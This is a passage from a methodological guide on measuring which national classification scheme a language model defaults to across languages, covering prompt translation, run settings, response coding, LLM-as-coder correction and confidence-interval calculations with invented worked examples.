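Classification questions need the same care, because a translated term may belong to only one of the schemes. If a translator replaces "prediabetes" with the Spanish for "impaired fasting glucose", the question uses WHO's category. For the tomato, a translator must choose among *verdura*, *hortaliza* and *vegetal*, none of which covers exactly the same foods as "vegetable". If no neutral wording exists, the team should drop the item.

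This advice seems to conflict with the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), in which government institutes tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages. They concluded that literal translation is insufficient and that translators should adapt prompts to each culture. Adaptation makes sense for testing safeguards, which have to work on the prompts people actually write, but in a test of defaults, a local name or institution would supply the clue that the prompt is meant to omit. Native speakers should still check that the wording sounds natural.

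Numbers can also reveal a location. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) audits test questions for American spellings, month-first dates, twelve-hour times and units such as miles. A blood glucose value in mg/dL may suggest an American laboratory, so the question should give the value in both mg/dL and mmol/L, or half the runs should use each unit.

Even a good translation is only one possible wording of a question. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, separated the variation in models' answers into variation due to what the user wants, how the user words it, and the model's own randomness. In their tests, larger models were slightly more sensitive to wording than smaller ones. A team can apply the same idea by writing three versions of each question in each language. If the answers to two Spanish versions differ from each other as much as the Spanish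 answers differ from the English ones, the difference between Spanish and English is not good evidence of a language effect.

### Running the prompts

1. **Fix the model.** Record the exact version, since a name that means "latest" can refer to a different model next month.
2. **Keep the normal settings.** Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. Use the value that real users get.
3. **Separate search from memory.** Run the test with web search off and again with it on, and report the two results separately.
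4. **Start a new conversation each time.** Turn off any memory of earlier chats.
5. **Ask the open question first.** Add no instruction about length or format, because this is closest to what a user would see.
6. **Then force one answer.** In new conversations, repeat the questions with an instruction to give a single best answer, as Wang and Suresh did.
7. **Repeat and shuffle.** Ask each question several times, in random order across languages, so that a change at the provider doesn't affect only one language.

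Setting the temperature to zero, as Jeripity Venkata did, makes the answers vary less, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against doing this just to reduce noise. If a model says "seven" 60% of the time at its normal temperature, it may say "seven" every time at zero. The test would then report 100% for that scheme, even though four in ten users get a different answer.

The team can't control every setting. A provider may add its own instructions or adapt answers to the user's location, and a developer who connects through the API, the interface for other software, can't see this. To check whether location or means of access changes the answers, the team can send the same prompts from two countries and through both the API and the public app. This test doesn't reveal the hidden instructions, so the results apply to the service on those dates rather than to the model alone.

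### Option order and answer format

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but the order of the options can change the model's answer. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) tested more than thirty open models on survey questions about values, each with five possible answers. It combined all 120 answer orders with two types of label (letters or numbers), three prompt endings and eight languages, making 5,760 versions of each question.

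The most consistent model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave its most common answer in about 59% of the versions, compared with 20% for random choice. Counting "agree" and "strongly agree" as one answer, and likewise for disagreement, raised the figure to 77%. Only seven models passed 40%. The same model could give nearly the same answer every time to some questions but vary its answers to others.

These figures overstate the problem for official categories. The questions asked for opinions, and the eight languages account for some of the variation. The researchers also took the most probable answer symbol instead of letting the model write a reply, and earlier studies they cite found that the two methods can disagree. But the results are a good reason not to trust a test that always lists "seven" before "six".

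The forced question therefore shouldn't list any options. If the product itself uses multiple choice, the team should show the options in every possible order equally often (two orders for two options, six for three). A list also reveals which schemes exist, so the team should put those results in a separate column from the open answers.

### Coding the responses

Coders give each response one of five labels. These examples answer the question about how many continents there are.

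| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One scheme, unlabelled | The response settles on one scheme's answer and doesn't name the scheme | "Seven," with the list |
| One scheme, labelled | It settles on one and says whose it is | "Seven, as American schools teach" |
| Several | It gives two or more and settles on none | "Seven in American schools, six in Argentine ones" |
| Asks | It asks which scheme the user needs and gives no answer yet | "Which country's schools do you mean?" |
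| No scheme identifiable | It is vague, refuses, or fits no scheme on the list | "It depends how you count" |

Some responses fit two rows. "Seven, as American schools teach, though many Argentine schools teach six" settles on seven, so the coder records it as "one scheme, labelled" and separately notes the alternative. A provisional answer that ends with a question also counts as one scheme, with a note about the question. The coder should identify the scheme from the category the answer gives, not from its label. For example, "Under WHO criteria, 104 is prediabetes" follows the American range, so the coder records the American scheme and notes that the label is wrong.

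From these codes, the team can calculate five measures:

- **Share of each scheme:** responses that settle on that scheme's answer, divided by all responses.
- **Labelling rate:** labelled responses, divided by all that settle on one scheme.
- **Rate of naming an alternative:** responses that mention more than one scheme, including those coded "several", divided by all responses.
- **Match with the stated country:** among prompts that name a country, the share of responses that settle on that country's documented scheme.
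- **Change with language:** a scheme's share in Spanish minus its share in English, for the same items and the same stated country.

For the first measure, the team should subtract how often the American answer would be right locally anyway, as *Location Not Found* does.

### Checking the coders

Coders should see the responses in random order without knowing which model wrote them, as in Wang and Suresh's audit. In that audit, the second coder labelled a sample covering every combination of model, language and instruction. The two coders had a kappa of 0.78 and settled their disagreements by discussion. It also helps to have each coder label some responses twice, since annotators in the joint testing exercise sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again.

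A language model can code thousands of responses cheaply, but it may share the default the test is meant to measure. If the coder model assumes there are seven continents, it might mark a correct Argentine list as fitting no scheme. Wang and Suresh used human coders for this reason. *Location Not Found* instead repeated its scoring with a second model, and the two sets of US bias scores had a correlation of 0.99. That shows the result didn't depend on one coder model, but two models can share a bias. The paper's human check found 92% agreement, but the sample was small, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 85% and 97%.

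The safer method is to give the coder model the answer sheet for each item, have people label a random sample, and correct the result for the coder's mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes this correction using two rates from the human-labelled sample. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the coder finds, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves out.

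Suppose a coder model reports that 55% of responses follow the American scheme. In an invented human check, its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity 85%. The corrected share is

(0.55 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.80 = 50%.

If the coder's specificity were 95% in English, a true share of 50% in both languages would appear as 55% in Spanish and 50% in English, a five-point difference created by the coder. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one model's correction for another without justification, and the same should apply to languages. Each combination of model and language needs its own human-coded sample, and the final interval should include the uncertainty from that sample.

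### A worked example with invented data

Suppose a team asks a model 20 questions in Spanish, ten times each, without naming a country. Of the 200 responses, 110 match the scheme taught in the United States. On five of the 20 questions, that scheme's answer is also correct in Argentina.

The observed share is 110/200, or 55%, and the expected overlap is 5/20, or 25%. The excess is therefore 30 percentage points.

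That excess includes responses to the five questions that can't distinguish the schemes. If the model always gave the shared answer to those questions, they account for 50 of the 110 responses. The other 60 come from the 150 responses to the remaining 15 questions. That is 40%, the same figure the table of invented results gives for Spanish without a country. The team should report the 40% too, because it is easier to interpret.

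The margin of error depends on how similar the answers to each question are. Ten answers to the same question are usually alike, so they carry less information than answers to ten different questions. The within-item correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different ones, and 1 if the model always gives the same answer to a given question. Here it is 0.5.

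1. The design effect, a standard formula from survey statistics, is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5.
2. The 200 responses are worth 200/5.5, or about 36 independent ones.
3. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 36.4), which is about 0.082, or 8.2 points.
4. The 95% interval is 1.96 times that, or about ±16 points.

A team that treated all 200 responses as independent would get a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200), or 3.5 points, and an interval of ±7. It would report an excess of 23 to 37 points, but the data support a wider range, 14 to 46. The model favours the American answer in this example, but the team can't tell whether the preference is slight or strong.

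A simpler method gives nearly the same result. The team can average the ten answers to each question, subtract 1 if the American answer is also the local one, and calculate the standard error from the 20 results. This also allows for chance in which questions the team chose. Miller warns that pooling every repeated answer gives the wrong standard error. When he grouped related questions on a reading test, the standard error was three times the naive one. The software library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations.

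With so few questions, even the corrected formula can give an interval that is too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed this by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, both for the usual intervals and for the version for grouped questions. If a model never gave the American answer, the usual formula would give an interval of ±0. For ungrouped questions, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. If the 20 questions are counted as 20 observations, the Wilson interval for that result runs from 0% to about 16%, so the model might still give an occasional American answer.

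### What more items would buy

These intervals use the same 55% share and correlation of 0.5.

| Questions | Answers to each | Total responses | Worth about | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | ±22 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 36 | ±16 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 39 | ±16 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 67 | ±12 points |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 133 | ±8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 | ±7 points |

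Asking the same 20 questions 50 times each takes five times as many responses as asking them ten times each, and adds almost no precision. However often the team repeats the questions, the responses can never be worth more than 20/0.5 = 40 independent ones. Spreading 200 responses over 100 questions instead of 20 halves the interval without any extra model use, but someone has to spend time documenting the schemes for the 80 additional questions.

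The new questions should also test different rules. Nine questions about fasting glucose readings from 101 to 109 mg/dL all test the same cut-off, and a model that applies the American range to 104 will probably do so at 107. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much this kind of repetition increases the variation in scores, using maths problems built from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 when they came from only ten. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike, so grouping them increased the variation less. If several questions depend on one rule, the team should treat the rule, not the question, as the unit in its calculations.

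The correlation of 0.5 is invented, and a real one could be much lower or higher. Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas had a correlation of 0.27 within prompts, which would give ±13 points here. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, JEV's most probable option was the same in all 30 calls for 83–89% of prompts. A correlation of 0.9 would give ±21 points, and the repeats would add almost no information. A small pilot can estimate the correlation. In Qiu's maths test, a pilot on 15 other questions predicted that concentrating the problems would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured figure was 3.52. Those are medians over 20 splits, and individual pilots were off by up to 16%.

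When comparing languages, the team should subtract the English share from the Spanish share question by question. Suppose each language has a standard error of 8.2 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated gives an interval of ±23 points for the difference. If questions that get the American answer in Spanish tend to get it in English too, with a correlation of 0.5, the paired interval is ±16 points.

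The team should also compare the model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a test on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If the difference between two identical Spanish runs exceeds the interval, either the procedure is faulty or the service changed between runs. The paper also estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions rather than single paraphrases.

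### Locales with no single official scheme

Scoring whether a model's scheme matches the stated country requires one correct answer per country, and some countries don't have one. Sources disagree about how many continents Portuguese schools teach, and a psychiatrist in London may use either the ICD or the DSM. If the team uses the more common scheme as the answer key, it will mark defensible answers as wrong.

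For such a country, the team can still measure which scheme the model uses and whether that changes with language. It should leave the country out of the match measure or accept every scheme that a source supports, and report how many items this affects. It could also make the question more specific. "Which ICD-10 category would an NHS record use?" has a documented answer in England, but because the question names the scheme, it tests what the model knows about ICD-10 rather than which scheme it uses by default.

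Removing one group of questions at a time will show whether a doubtful answer key drives the result. Wang and Suresh removed one topic or one model at a time, and the direction of their language effect never changed. The size of the effect was much less certain. With no system prompt, American developers' models followed Chinese rules 42.5 points more often when prompted in Chinese than in English, with a 95% interval from 17 to 65.

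### What counts as a good result

The team has to choose a policy for each group of questions before it runs the test, because the policy determines what counts as a good score. When the country changes, the model should keep the same scheme if the policy is a fixed default, but switch if the policy is to fit the scheme to the user.

| Policy | Good result on items where the schemes differ |
|---|---|
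| One fixed scheme | The chosen scheme's share and the labelling rate are both near 100%, and neither changes with language or country |
| Several schemes | Nearly all responses give each relevant scheme, whatever the language |
| The scheme that fits the user | The match with the stated country is near 100% in both languages, including when language and country conflict. With no country, the answer names its scheme |
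| A question back | Nearly all responses ask when the prompt names no country, and almost none do when it names one |

Under the fixed policy, a low match with the stated country is expected and doesn't count against the model. A product for NHS coders should keep using ICD-10 even if a user writes in Spanish. Under the policy of fitting the user, the language effect should be close to zero when the prompt states a country. If it doesn't, the scheme can vary somewhat with language as long as each answer names the scheme it uses, as in the English and Spanish answers about continents.

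On control items, all four policies should produce the same category in every language, without a list of schemes or a question about the user's country. The forced answers shouldn't affect whether a model passes, because the instruction forbids the comparisons and questions that two of the policies require.

The pass mark also has to suit the number of questions. Suppose a company wants to show that its model's choice of scheme matches the stated country at least 90% of the time. If the model answers all 20 questions in a test correctly, the lower end of the Wilson interval is only about 84%. The company would need at least 35 questions, all answered correctly, for the lower end to reach 90%.
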